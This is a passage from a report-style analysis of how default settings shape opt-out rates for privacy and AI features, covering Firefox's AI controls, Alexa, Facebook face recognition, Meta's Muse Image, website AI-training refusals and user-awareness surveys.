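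The national opt-out rate was five times the rate in the trial regions, though nine in ten people still kept the default after months of national news coverage. The most obvious difference between the two is the public argument, from which people learned that the record existed and heard reasons to refuse it. Opting out was also much easier than it was for American bank customers, because people could do it online or by phone. The deadline gave them a reason to act, since anyone who did nothing would soon have a record. Because these influences coincided, it is impossible to tell from the figures how much each contributed.

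Enrolment of 90% did not mean that patients or doctors were using the records. An automatically created record contains little until a doctor, pharmacist or hospital adds to it. In January 2020, a year after the deadline, about half of the roughly 23 million records were still empty. As with American pensions, the default had a more reliable effect on who had an account than on how much they benefited from it.

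### Low uptake as a reason to remove an option

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would remove end-to-end encryption from Instagram direct messages on May 8. Its spokesperson explained that "very few people were opting in". Sifaoui (2026), in *Built to fail*, objects that Meta caused the low uptake itself by leaving the setting off by default and offering it only in some regions. WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, has had encryption on by default since 2016, and Sifaoui argues that removing it there would be politically unviable.

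Low uptake is weak evidence of low demand. In a hypothetical case where 5% of users know that an encryption setting exists, 40% of those want it and half of those who want it switch it on, uptake is 1%. Yet 40% of all users might want the setting if they knew about it. Low uptake does suggest that few people wanted encryption badly enough to look for it, although some who did may already have been using WhatsApp. Meta could have measured demand by offering the setting to a random sample of users and counting how many accepted.

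Meta may also have had other reasons. Sifaoui notes that a US law requiring platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours took effect eleven days after the cutoff. She also notes that Meta had projected that default encryption could cut reports of child abuse by about 65%. She does not claim that the law's timing explains the decision.

A company can make the opposite argument about a feature it ships switched on, claiming that the feature is popular because many people leave it on. In both cases, it is a mistake to treat the effect of a default as a preference. Together, the two arguments support whichever default the company chose.

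### Opt-out rates from 1% to 46%

The table lists opt-out rates for settings that stayed on unless a person turned them off. It leaves out the 64% who refused tracking on Apple's prompt, because they had to answer a question rather than switch off a default.

| Default | Opt-out rate | How people met the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked cookie boxes, Cookiebot sites | 1% of those who answered | A banner on the way to a web page |
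| My Health Record, 2016 trials | 1.9% | A regional trial with little controversy |
| Sharing by US financial companies | About 5% or less | A long notice in the post |
| Android advertising identifier, US | At most 6% of ad traffic | A switch in the settings |
| My Health Record, national rollout | 9.9% | Months of news coverage and a deadline |
| Pre-ticked cookie boxes, German site | 16% of those who answered | A banner on the way to a web page |
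| Apple advertising identifier, US, before the change | 21% of adult ad traffic | A switch in the settings |
| Apple's permission for apps to ask, US, a year later | 46% of adult ad traffic | Repeated prompts from different apps |

The lowest rates came from settings that people saw only once or while trying to do something else. The highest rate came from Apple users, who saw the prompts repeatedly and could stop them in every app with one switch. The people most annoyed by the prompts had the most reason to look for that switch.

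Opt-out rates can differ even when the switches are similar. Before Apple's change, its users limited tracking far more often than Android users did. Kraft and colleagues cannot determine whether this difference comes from the companies' designs or from the kind of people who buy each phone. The opt-out rate for one company's AI feature is therefore not a reliable guide to the rate for another's.

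GitHub's training setting is more like the settings that few people switched off, because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. Gmail's summaries appear repeatedly, as Apple's prompts did, but turning them off also removes people's inbox tabs. Apple's users lost nothing comparable when they blocked the prompts, so 46% is probably too high an estimate for Gmail.

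## Records of AI features after release

Companies have released AI features to hundreds of millions of people but have published very little about how those people used the settings. The best-known cases are the Firefox browser, Amazon's Alexa, Facebook's face recognition and an Instagram image tool that lasted three days. At most two figures are available for each. A study of opt-outs from AI training on 3.4 million websites is much more detailed, but it covers the choices of website owners.

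### Firefox's off-switch

Mozilla added a panel called AI controls to the desktop version of Firefox on February 24, 2026. Its main switch, "Block AI enhancements", hides the browser's generative AI features, any that Mozilla adds later, and the pop-ups that promote them. People can also control features individually. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* lists five features at launch: page translation, descriptions of images in PDFs, suggestions for grouping tabs, key points in link previews, and a chatbot in the sidebar.

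By June, 1% of Firefox users had used the main AI switch and another 3% had turned off particular features, according to The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*, which relied on a CNET interview with Mozilla's chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo. The article puts Firefox's audience at about 200 million people a month, so if the percentages refer to monthly users, they amount to about 2 million and 6 million people. Enzor-DeMeo gave the same figures in August and added that people were more likely to turn off features that felt close to generative AI than features like translation. The figures may have stayed the same because the people who wanted the switch used it early, or because Enzor-DeMeo was repeating the earlier count.

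Several of the features were never running, so The Next Web's conclusion that everyone else "left everything on" is misleading. Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* defines three states. "Available" means that people can see and use the feature. "Enabled" means that they have opted in. "Blocked" means that they can't see or use it, and Firefox deletes any AI model it had downloaded for it.

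The default setting is "Available", under which the sidebar chatbot does nothing until the person picks a provider, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Smart Window, a newer feature whose assistant can work with a person's open tabs and browsing history, also requires permission, according to Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*. The 96% who turned nothing off therefore include people who use the features, people who saw them and ignored them, and people who never opened one.

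A feature's setting does not always show whether someone uses it. In Mozilla's published source code for the settings page, translation has no "enabled" state, so someone who translates pages every day has the same setting as someone who has never translated one.

Firefox users have argued about whether its AI features are opt-in or opt-out. On Mozilla's support forum, bapplegate complained in *AI features seem to be opt-out instead of opt-in* that an update had turned AI features on and left the user to block them. Someone replied that "Available" means opt-in, because a feature does not work in that state. That is true of the chatbot but not of translation, which people can use without enabling anything. Most of the features run only if the user opts in, but appear on the screen unless the user opts out.

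A button that does nothing until clicked takes up almost none of people's time, and the postponement model predicts that few will bother to remove it. Firefox's 1% is therefore a poor forecast for Gmail's automatic summaries but a better one for Gmail's "Help me write."

The 3% would also look different as a share of the people who had come across the features. Suppose that 10% of users have noticed the chatbot and 3% of all users have blocked it. If everyone who blocked it had noticed it first, the opt-out rate among those who noticed is 30%. (The 10% is invented, and Mozilla has not published a rate for the chatbot alone.)

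### How Mozilla could have counted

Enzor-DeMeo did not explain how Mozilla arrived at its figures. Firefox sends Mozilla some data on how people use its settings. In the request *Add granular telemetry for AI Controls preference changes* on Mozilla's public bug tracker, sopsal (2026) noted that Firefox already logged changes to the main switch but not to individual features. Mozilla added logging for individual features in the next version, so it may have missed some of the earliest changes.

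People can also stop Firefox from sending this data, as Mozilla's *Manage technical and interaction data collection settings in Firefox* explains. If the 1% comes from this data, it leaves them out, and people who refuse data collection probably block AI more often than others. Suppose that 5% of users send no data and that a fifth of them block AI, compared with 1% of everyone else. The true rate is then 0.95% plus 1%, or nearly twice the published figure. (The 5% and the fifth are invented.)

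The denominator of the 1% figure may include people who never had the switch. Mozilla announced the controls for desktop computers, but PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the figure covered both mobile and desktop. If it includes phone users who had no such panel, the desktop rate is higher than 1%. Mozilla's *AIControls* also describes how administrators can block the features for a whole organisation or lock them as available, so some installations reflect an employer's decision.

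The switch is easy to use. Turning the block on takes one more click than turning it off, because a confirmation box first lists the features that will disappear. That extra click is unlikely to explain a rate as low as 1%.

### Alexa and the choice of denominator

Amazon's Echo speakers normally send recordings of voice commands to the company's cloud. Some customers could turn this off with the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting, which made the speaker process commands itself. Amazon removed the setting on March 28, 2025. It said that less than 0.03% of customers used it and that its new generative AI features needed the cloud, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*.

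Few customers could have used it. The setting worked on only three devices, and only for people in the United States whose device was set to English. Amazon did not say whether "customers" meant everyone with Alexa or only those who had the setting. If it meant everyone with Alexa, the rate among people who could use the setting is

rate among eligible customers = rate among all customers ÷ share of customers who were eligible.

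The same correction applies to awareness. The table starts from 0.03% and shows the result for several hypothetical shares of eligible customers. The last column assumes that one in ten eligible customers knew about the setting.

| Share of customers who were eligible | Opt-out rate among eligible customers | Opt-out rate among eligible customers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 3% |
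| 2% | 1.5% | 15% |

The published figure is consistent with every row. In the bottom row, about one in seven people who had a real choice refused to send recordings, which would be higher than the 9.9% who left Australia's health record system. But if Amazon had already counted only eligible customers, the top row applies and hardly anyone wanted the setting.

Even the list of eligible devices is uncertain. SecurityWeek lists the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15. Amazon's help text, as quoted in the blog post *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, lists the fourth-generation Echo instead of the Echo Dot. According to the same text, several other models could use the setting if they shared a home network with one of the three. This adds more eligible speakers than eligible households, because each household still needed one of the three devices.

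Opting out also disabled live translation, automatic switching between languages and a reading aid for children, so some customers who disliked sending recordings may have kept the default. After a customer opted out, Alexa still sent audio to the cloud for functions such as phone calls.

When the setting ended, Amazon moved the people using it, who had chosen the strongest protection, to a weaker setting called "Don't save recordings". Their commands now go to the cloud, but Amazon does not keep the audio. The new setting also disables Voice ID, which tells speakers apart by voice, according to WashU, the news site of Washington University in St. Louis.

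Amazon's argument that few people had opted out has the same weakness as Meta's low-uptake argument for removing encryption from Instagram messages. Amazon's separate argument about the need for cloud processing would apply however many people had opted out.

### Facebook's face recognition under two defaults

Facebook's face recognition is the only feature in these company cases whose default changed. From 2010 Facebook recognised people in photos by default, and from 2019 they had to opt in. Meta announced in November 2021 that it would shut the system down. Pesenti, then Meta's vice president for AI, wrote in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* that more than a third of daily users had opted in, and that the company would delete more than a billion people's templates, the data it used to identify each face.

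A third is a high share for an opt-in setting. Almost nobody ticked the empty boxes in the German cookie experiment. The Facebook figure is closer to the 36% of iPhone ad traffic that came from people who allowed tracking when an app asked. Perhaps Facebook also asked its users directly, so they did not have to look for a setting. Pesenti does not say how people opted in, or whether those whose face recognition was already on in 2019 had to choose again. If some people's old settings carried over, "opted in" overstates how many made a choice.

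Facebook users also benefited from opting in. The system notified them when they appeared in other people's photos, suggested whom to tag, and identified friends in pictures for blind users. GitHub users get no such benefit from letting it train on their data, so probably less than a third would opt in.

Pesenti reports that just over 33% of daily users had face recognition on in 2021 but does not give the share before 2019. The earlier share cannot exceed 100%, so the default effect was at most 67 percentage points. If opt-out rates were like those for the privacy settings in the previous section, which ranged from 1% to 46%, the earlier share would be between 54% and 99% and the default effect between about 21 and 66 points, a range too wide to be of much use.

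Even an exact opt-out rate for the earlier period would not show how much the default mattered. The two defaults began nearly a decade apart, and in that time people heard much more about facial recognition and Facebook gained and lost users. Apple's change of default was easier to interpret because Android phones kept the old rule. Nobody outside Facebook has an equivalent group of users who kept the 2010 default after 2019.

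The opt-in rate also understates how many people the system affected. Pesenti described the system as evaluating the faces in a photo to match them against the database of people who had opted in. Presumably it also evaluated the faces of people who had not opted in, since it could not know whose they were before checking, although Meta kept no template for those people.

Meta shut down a feature that more than a third of its daily users had chosen, citing growing concern about the technology and a lack of clear rules from regulators. Amazon cited lack of demand when it removed a setting that few customers could use. Uptake alone therefore does not predict which options companies will keep.

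### Three days of Muse Image

On Tuesday, July 7, 2026, Meta released Muse Image, an image generator inside its Meta AI chatbot. Users could tag any adult's public Instagram account to put that person's likeness into a new picture. Meta did not notify people when others used their likenesses, and anyone who objected had to opt out, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*. This was an opt-out design, though some coverage called it an "automatic opt-in".

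Objections came from several sources within two days. Hannah Einbinder, an actor known for the television series "Hacks", told Instagram users that Meta had turned the feature on automatically and urged them to turn it off. On Thursday SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, advised its members and everyone else on Instagram to opt out, and published instructions. It said that only a clear and conspicuous opt-in was acceptable for such uses. The talent agency CAA asked for documented consent and for artists to be able to set their own terms. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected on behalf of ordinary users, who might discover that strangers had used their faces in experiments.

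Meta first replied that the tool had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory pictures of real people, but critics had objected to Meta including people without asking, whatever the pictures showed. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, told Axios that the company was considering what to do next. On Friday Meta withdrew the feature. The company said it had intended to give people control over the use of their public content but had "missed the mark", Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported for Reuters in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. Stan (2026) called the default a fatal design flaw in *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash*.

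CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), a law firm's summary published later that month, adds that scammers could have used the tool to impersonate people, and that it was unclear whether Meta would delete existing pictures of someone who opted out. People who learned of the feature from a picture of themselves might therefore have been unable to get that picture deleted by opting out.

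Protest can protect more people than individual opt-outs can. Each opt-out protects one account, so if 3% of account holders had opted out, strangers could still have used the other 97%. Withdrawing the feature protected everyone, including people who had never heard of it, and required only enough objectors to make keeping it embarrassing. A union and a talent agency could mobilize objectors quickly because the people they represent earn a living from their faces and already had demands about digital copies.

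The feature was also unusually hard to defend. The people whose faces it used got nothing from it, whereas someone who receives a Gmail summary may save some time. The harm was easy to picture, unlike the effect of training a model on someone's code. Meta could also withdraw the tool easily, because few people depended on it three days after launch.

These explanations are guesses from one case, which attracted attention partly because the protest worked. Google extended Gmail's summaries to work and school accounts in November despite complaints about them. That contrast fits the idea that protest is weaker when users get some benefit, but Google and Meta differ in many other ways.

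Protest also succeeded with Firefox. Enzor-DeMeo had already planned some way to turn off AI features, but users' angry reaction to talk of AI in the browser made Mozilla build it sooner. About 1% of users then turned all of the features off. The Next Web inferred that people wanted the option but did not want to use it. A simpler explanation is that a protest and an opt-out rate reflect different groups. One percent of Firefox's users is two million people, and far fewer than that could fill Mozilla's forums with complaints.

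Meta has not published an opt-out rate for Muse Image, so it is unknown whether people would have used its off-switch as rarely as Firefox's. Any such rate would be a poor guide to normal behaviour, because it would cover only three days, during which a union was circulating opt-out instructions.

### Websites that refuse AI training

Some default settings opt people out of AI. European Union copyright law lets developers copy lawfully accessible web pages for data mining unless the rightholder has reserved that use in machine-readable form. Most websites that reserve it do so in robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages automated crawlers may collect. Many site owners have never written this file because the company that hosts their site or provides their online shop writes it for them.

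To find out who was actually making websites' refusals of AI crawling and training, Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3,445,751 websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The addresses came from Common Crawl, a public web archive that AI developers use for training data. Lawenda checked each site for robots.txt lines that blocked known AI crawlers from the whole site, tags or labels that refused AI training, and written statements in a few standard files. About 1.3% of the sites (45,837) opted out, with rates from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

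The next step was to work out who had written each refusal. Lawenda compared the files with the templates that platforms use and sorted the opt-outs into four groups:

- vendor defaults, where the platform refuses unless the owner changes the setting
- vendor options, where the platform offers a refusal that the owner must switch on
- shared files, which match no template but are identical on at least two sites
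- individual files, which appear on only one site.

Vendor defaults accounted for 78% of opt-outs in the Czech Republic and 71% in Slovakia, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries.

Opt-out rates vary widely across countries mainly because of one company, Shoptet, a platform for online shops in the Czech and Slovak markets whose default refuses AI training. Without its template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. Both are close to the rates elsewhere, which run from 0.58% to 1.68% once the largest single source in each country is removed. The share of owners who refuse for themselves varies much less than the share for whom a platform refuses.

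A platform can account for most opt-outs without being very large. Shoptet's template adds about 3 percentage points to the Czech opt-out rate, and about 60% of Czech Shoptet shops carry the opt-out. Shoptet therefore runs only about one in twenty of the Czech sites in the study but produces more than three-quarters of their opt-outs.

The study also compares refusals that are on by default with refusals that owners must switch on.

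| Platform | Design | Share of its sites that refuse AI training |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | Refuses unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | Refuses unless the owner changes it | 60–67% |
| Cloudflare's managed file | Owner must switch it on | 0.3–2.1% |
| Squarespace | Owner must switch it on | 0.2% |

These gaps are as large as any in the research on cookie banners, but Lawenda did not assign platforms at random, and the owners of a Polish shop and a Squarespace site may view AI differently. Lawenda also identifies platforms partly from the same file that contains the refusal. This misses shops that replaced the file, which probably makes the defaults look stronger than they are.

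Shoptet's own history is better evidence. Archived copies of 25 of its shops show that the refusal appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which suggests a single update by the platform. By October, more than 60% of its shops had the refusal, so within two months one company's decision had changed more sites than years of voluntary opting out. About 1% allow every use, and the rest have no line, for reasons that are less clear. Their owners may have cleared the setting, though so many people rarely change a default that quickly, or the update may not have reached every shop.

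### A random sample from Slovakia

The 71% figure for Slovakia falls when the sample changes. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so its archive rarely includes sites that block its crawler. A list drawn from that archive therefore misses many of the sites that block AI most thoroughly. To measure the gap, Lawenda drew 10,000 addresses at random from the Slovak registry, which publishes every registered domain, and reached 7,787 of them.

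In this sample 4.30% of sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. Vendor defaults accounted for 30% of the opt-outs, against 71% on that list, and individual files for 47%, against 22%. The upper end of the 15% to 78% range is therefore probably too high for the whole web in these countries. No other registry in the study publishes its list, so nobody can make the same correction for the Czech Republic.

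A different error understates the platforms' influence. In a sample of the files, a language model classified 43% of the "individual" ones as machine-generated, so website owners wrote fewer refusals than were attributed to them. Cloudflare also asks the owners of new sites whether to block AI crawlers within its network, and that block does not appear in the files Lawenda collected.

Popular websites opt out of AI training more often than others in all five countries, even after adjusting for platform. Among the 131 German sites in the world's 10,000 most popular, 31.3% opt out. Owners of popular sites may have more staff to deal with such settings or more valuable content to protect, while small shops may prefer to remain visible to AI assistants. Lawenda did not ask owners for their reasons. Lawenda calls the result "delegated consent", meaning a signal that an intermediary sets for someone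 else. Whether this signal legally counts as the owner's decision is unsettled.

### Limits common to the company figures

Mozilla, Amazon and Meta each chose which figure to publish and when. Amazon released its 0.03% while defending the removal of a privacy setting. Enzor-DeMeo's 1% is more believable because it was mildly embarrassing for someone who had rushed out the switch, but it also suits a company that is adding AI to its browser. Companies would have little reason to announce that many people were turning off a feature, so published opt-out rates are probably lower than typical ones.

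None of the three companies stated exactly whom it counted. Outsiders could compare two features only if each company published how many people had the setting, how many had seen the feature, and how many changed the setting within a stated period. These numbers matter because, as the Alexa table shows, the same 0.03% can correspond to a rate 500 times as high.

The company figures also lack a comparison group. Mozilla gave everyone the same default, so Firefox's 1% can't be compared with the share of people who would have switched the features on if Mozilla had shipped them blocked. Shoptet's update comes closest to a usable comparison because archived copies show the same shops before and after it. Lawenda suggests treating such default changes as natural experiments.

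## Surveys of what users know and want

An opt-out rate does not reveal whether the people who kept a feature knew they had it. Surveys can ask them, but the answer depends on which kind of knowledge the question is about. A default-on AI feature involves four levels of awareness:

- product awareness: knowing that a product contains AI
- status awareness: knowing that the AI is on in one's own account
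- data awareness: knowing what data the AI uses, and for what
- switch awareness: knowing that one can turn it off.

Users can know some things about an AI feature and not others. Someone who reads Gmail's summaries every morning knows they are on but may not know that a setting controls them. A programmer may have read that GitHub trains on what people type into Copilot without knowing whether their own account allows it.

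### Recognising AI in everyday products

In late 2024 the polling company Gallup asked nearly 4,000 American adults whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the previous seven days. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports that 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% were unsure. Gallup then asked about six kinds of product: voice assistants, navigation apps, weather apps, social media, streaming services and online shops. It found that 99% had used at least one that week, and 83% had used four or more. Gallup concluded that 64% of Americans use AI without realising it.

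That conclusion depends on counting a weather app as an AI product. Gallup defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", and a person could reasonably think a weather forecast does not qualify. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri are a fairer test. Half of adults had used one that week, including 35% of those who said they had not used AI and 47% of those who were unsure. Weighted by group size, about half of the people who had used a voice assistant did not say they had used AI.

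Both surveys that report very low recognition had sponsors with an interest in AI. Gallup worked with Telescope. Gallup describes Telescope as promoting the responsible advancement of technology, while Jones (2025), in *Gallup Survey*, calls it an AI investor. Talker Research surveyed 2,000 adults for the phone maker Samsung and reported that nine in ten Americans use AI on their phones but only 38% realise it. The survey counted autocorrect and automatic screen brightness as AI.

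Wording matters at least as much as the sponsor. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, regularly asks people how often they think they interact with AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% answered at least several times a week in August 2024. Gallup's 36% came little more than three months later. Gallup let people answer no or unsure, but Pew did not offer "never" or "not sure", which probably explains much of the 21-point gap. By February 2026 Pew's figure had risen to 66%.

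Surveys can more easily measure whether people recognize AI when the question names a feature. In February 2026, 60% of Pew's 5,119 respondents said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they did not and 10% were unsure. Only 2% to 4% of people who owned a thermostat, doorbell or vacuum cleaner were unsure whether it used AI. The difference may be because search companies add summaries without asking, whereas people choose their doorbells and shops advertise the AI in them.

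A general question about AI probably makes people think of chatbots. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 29% of respondents named chatbots as the first kind of AI they thought of, while 3% named search engines. Someone who never opens ChatGPT may therefore say they rarely use AI, even if their email program summarises every long thread.

None of these surveys measured status awareness, since none asked respondents whether a particular setting was on in their own account. People who read search summaries evidently know that the summaries are on.

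### What chatbot users know about training

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, measured data awareness and switch awareness in the same people. In June and July 2024 they surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week, and included two questions about training. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, after screening 3,270 people who closely matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity.

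| Question, slightly shortened | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot's parent company use your inputs to build a better version? | 35.8% | 10.5% | 53.8% |
| Is it possible to opt out of that use? | 14.1% | 9.4% | 76.5% |

Even if everyone who knew about the opt-out also knew about training, three in five of those who knew about training did not know they could refuse. The 14.1% is also a rough ceiling on this group's opt-out rate, since few people can have opted out without knowing they could.

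These figures may overstate or understate awareness. Some people who answered yes may have guessed. Some who said the company did not train on their inputs may have been right, because two-thirds of the sample used chatbots at work, and companies often exempt business accounts from training. The survey is more than two years old, so awareness may have risen. It covered only chatbots that people open on purpose, not what Grosse and Ebert call "unconscious" use, such as AI built into a search engine, where awareness is probably lower.

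Awareness of training was much higher in a German survey that asked about one well-publicised case. In June 2025, 73% of 1,000 Meta users in Germany said they had heard of the company's plans to train AI on personal data, PPC Land reported. Meta had begun the training on May 27. Users who had heard of the plans may not have known whether their own posts were covered.

Users can also know that a setting exists without understanding what it does. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each person rated four of nine privacy and security controls. Some who saw an opt-out from training could not tell whether their words would train only their own chatbot or everyone's. *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency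 Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users often assumed that opting out removed what a model had already learned from them.

Some participants in the emotional support study first learned from the opt-out that companies might train on their chats by default. They rated a chatbot that offered this opt-out as less protective than one that let them delete conversations. A survey that asks whether people can opt out may also teach them that training happens, so it should ask about training first.

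### Distrust and the demand for control

In Pew's 2026 survey, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and only 8% had quite a bit or a great deal. Most (71%) expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure. In Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University, only 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. In the same survey, 70% called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, but the survey measures attitudes rather than recognition, and these self-ratings are weak evidence that people know their own settings.

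People can distrust companies without wanting opt-in. The clearest figures on whether people want their data used for training come from the German survey, which the Austrian privacy group noyb commissioned from the Gallup Institute. noyb (2025) reports that 7% of the Meta users wanted the company to use their data for AI. Another 66% actively opposed it, according to MLex's *Meta's AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025), leaving about a quarter who did neither. noyb campaigns against Meta's training without consent and uses the survey to argue that users do not expect their data to be used this way. More neutral wording would probably narrow the gap between 66% and 7%, but the gap is too wide for it to be likely to reverse.

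The demand for control over AI features in general looks weaker. Shift, which makes a web browser, found that 51% of respondents thought it important to be able to customise or limit AI features, PPC Land reported. One might have expected more, since it is easy to agree with such a statement. By contrast, *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) found that most of its 109 respondents wanted to see and influence system prompts, the hidden instructions that companies give their AI models. That result may overstate demand, because the survey had just told respondents that the prompts were hidden, and few people would then turn down a say over them.

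None of these results shows how people would choose between opt-in and opt-out for the same feature. Someone who does not want Meta to train on their posts might still accept an opt-out rule if refusing were easy. A direct test would be to describe one feature, its benefit and the data it uses, and ask respondents which default the company should set.

Online complaints are more specific about defaults. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, collected about 2.5 million posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, dated December 2022 to July 2024. They trained a language model to find the posts about security or privacy, which made up 1.2% of the total, and read 440 of them closely. Many users objected that ChatGPT trained on their chats by default and that the opt-out was hard to find. One noticed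 that OpenAI had renamed the setting "improve the model for everyone" while published guides still used the old name. Among the security and privacy posts, 22.5% concerned how companies use data, including for training, and 11.1% concerned transparency and control. These percentages cover only posts about security or privacy, so they do not show how common the complaints are among all users.

### Why so few people use the switches

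Far fewer people act on these views than express them. About 1% of Firefox users turned off all of the browser's AI features. Kwesi and colleagues showed people a training opt-out, and 14% of them had used one in their emotional conversations with chatbots. Enzor-DeMeo warns that the Firefox figure doesn't mean people love AI, and cites Pew's finding that 59% lack confidence in AI companies.

Some of this gap may come from comparing different people. Pew found that 49% of adults use chatbots and 59% distrust AI companies, so at least 8% must do both. The overlap is probably much larger, because younger adults use AI more than older adults and are also more pessimistic about it. Among adults under 30, 48% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

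Ignorance of the opt-out is the explanation with the most direct evidence, at least for training. Only 14.1% of British chatbot users knew about the opt-out. If the German rate of opposition, 66%, applied to them and to other users alike, about 9% of users would know about the opt-out and object to training. Even if all of them opted out, more than nine in ten users would leave training on, although two-thirds of all users opposed it. This calculation combines data from two countries and two years, and people who know about the opt-out may object more than others.

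The effect of effort is harder to isolate. Some Reddit users could not find the switch, but a survey that tests only knowledge cannot distinguish people who looked and gave up from people who never looked, because both may answer "don't know". Kwesi and colleagues found that 46% of the people they showed the option to delete a conversation had used it, compared with 14% for the training opt-out. Effort alone is unlikely to explain this gap, since deletion has to be repeated and opting out usually takes one visit to a settings page. Participants also understood deletion better, and some worried about a partner or relative reading their chats, a risk that a training opt-out does not reduce.

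People may also object sincerely but only mildly. Some of the Reddit users preferred convenience to privacy. A yes-or-no question counts mild and strong objections equally, so the noyb figures don't measure how many of the 66% would spend five minutes looking for a setting.

Some users may distrust AI companies in general but trust the one they use. Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 American users of AI tools. Fourteen said popularity was a main reason for choosing a tool, and ten of those took it as a sign of better security and privacy. The sample is small, but the finding fits the theory of implied endorsement, since a user who assumes that a popular product is safe has little reason to check its settings.

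About one in six participants in the emotional support study (59 people) believed that no control could give them meaningful protection. About half of Grosse and Ebert's respondents either gave their chatbot no sensitive information or always edited it out, so they have less reason to opt out.

Survey wording could also exaggerate users' wishes. The gap between Pew's and Gallup's figures suggests that wording can shift people's answers about their own behaviour by many points, and opinions about an unfamiliar subject are probably less stable. Researchers could test this by mentioning the benefits of training to a random half of a sample and leaving them out of the question for the other half.

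Existing data show that ignorance is common and limits opt-outs from training. They are not enough to rank the other explanations, because none of these studies recorded knowledge, wishes and actual settings for the same people.

### Asking people whose setting is known

Surveys also miss what people have in mind when they use a feature. Someone who correctly answers a question about training may not think of it while typing a description of their symptoms. Pew's cumulative response rate was 3%, counting everyone who declined at each stage of recruitment. Pew adjusts its results to match the population on characteristics such as age and education, but it cannot fully correct for people who refuse surveys because they dislike handing over information. Surveys of users also leave out bystanders.

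A better survey would sample people whose actual setting is known. A company could draw accounts at random and ask each person whether the feature is on, what data it uses and whether they can turn it off. The company could then describe the feature neutrally and ask whether the person wants it. Independent researchers could do the same with volunteers who share a screenshot of their settings after answering, since opening the settings page earlier would show them the switch.

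People who do not know their setting may still guess correctly. Suppose that a share k of people know their setting and that a share g of the rest say "on" whatever the truth is. Then

share saying "on" when the feature is on = k + (1 − k)g

share saying "on" when the feature is off = (1 − k)g.

To estimate how many people know whether a feature is on, researchers can take the percentage of people with it on who say it is on, and subtract the percentage of people with it off who say the same. If those figures were 55% and 35%, to take an invented example, only 20% would know. The people with the feature off must be ones whose setting the company left off, because those who turned it off themselves probably remember doing so. A company running a randomised trial of the default would have both groups. The method assumes that people in the two groups are equally likely to know their setting,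 which is more plausible for AI training on users' data than for a summary that appears on the screen.

Combining the answers with the settings would separate several of the explanations for why people keep a feature on.

| Knows it is on | Wants it on | Likely reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Preference |
| Yes | No | Effort, postponement, a mild objection or doubt about the switch |
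| No | Yes | The default happens to suit them |
| No | No | Ignorance |

A survey could end by offering everyone who said they did not want the feature a one-click way to turn it off. Those who accept probably left it on because they did not know about the setting, found it too much effort to change, or kept putting it off. Those who decline probably object only mildly or doubt that the switch would work, and researchers could ask them which.

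## Whether leaving a feature on counts as consent

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) sets out a method for working out some of what people wanted, without asking them, from how they behaved under both defaults. The 2003 organ donation experiment, in which 42% agreed to be donors under opt-in and 82% under opt-out, illustrates the method.

### Working back from two defaults

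If nobody rejects an option merely because it is the default, the 42% who sign up under opt-in would also stay in under opt-out, and the 18% who decline under opt-out would not sign up under opt-in. The other 40% would end up with whatever the default is.

True support for donating therefore lies between 42%, if none of the people who follow the default want to donate, and 82%, if they all do. Among the 60% whom the default does not move, support is 42/60, or 70%. If p₀ is the share who end up with the option under opt-in and p₁ is the share under opt-out, then

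support among people unmoved by the default = p₀ ÷ (p₀ + 1 − p₁).

The method also assumes that chance decides which default each person gets, and that the default does not change what people want. The second assumption may fail for AI features, since people can come to like what they start out with. Finally, the method assumes that people who would choose the same option under either default really prefer it. Someone who misunderstands AI training will probably misunderstand it under both defaults, and the method would count their mistaken choice as a preference.

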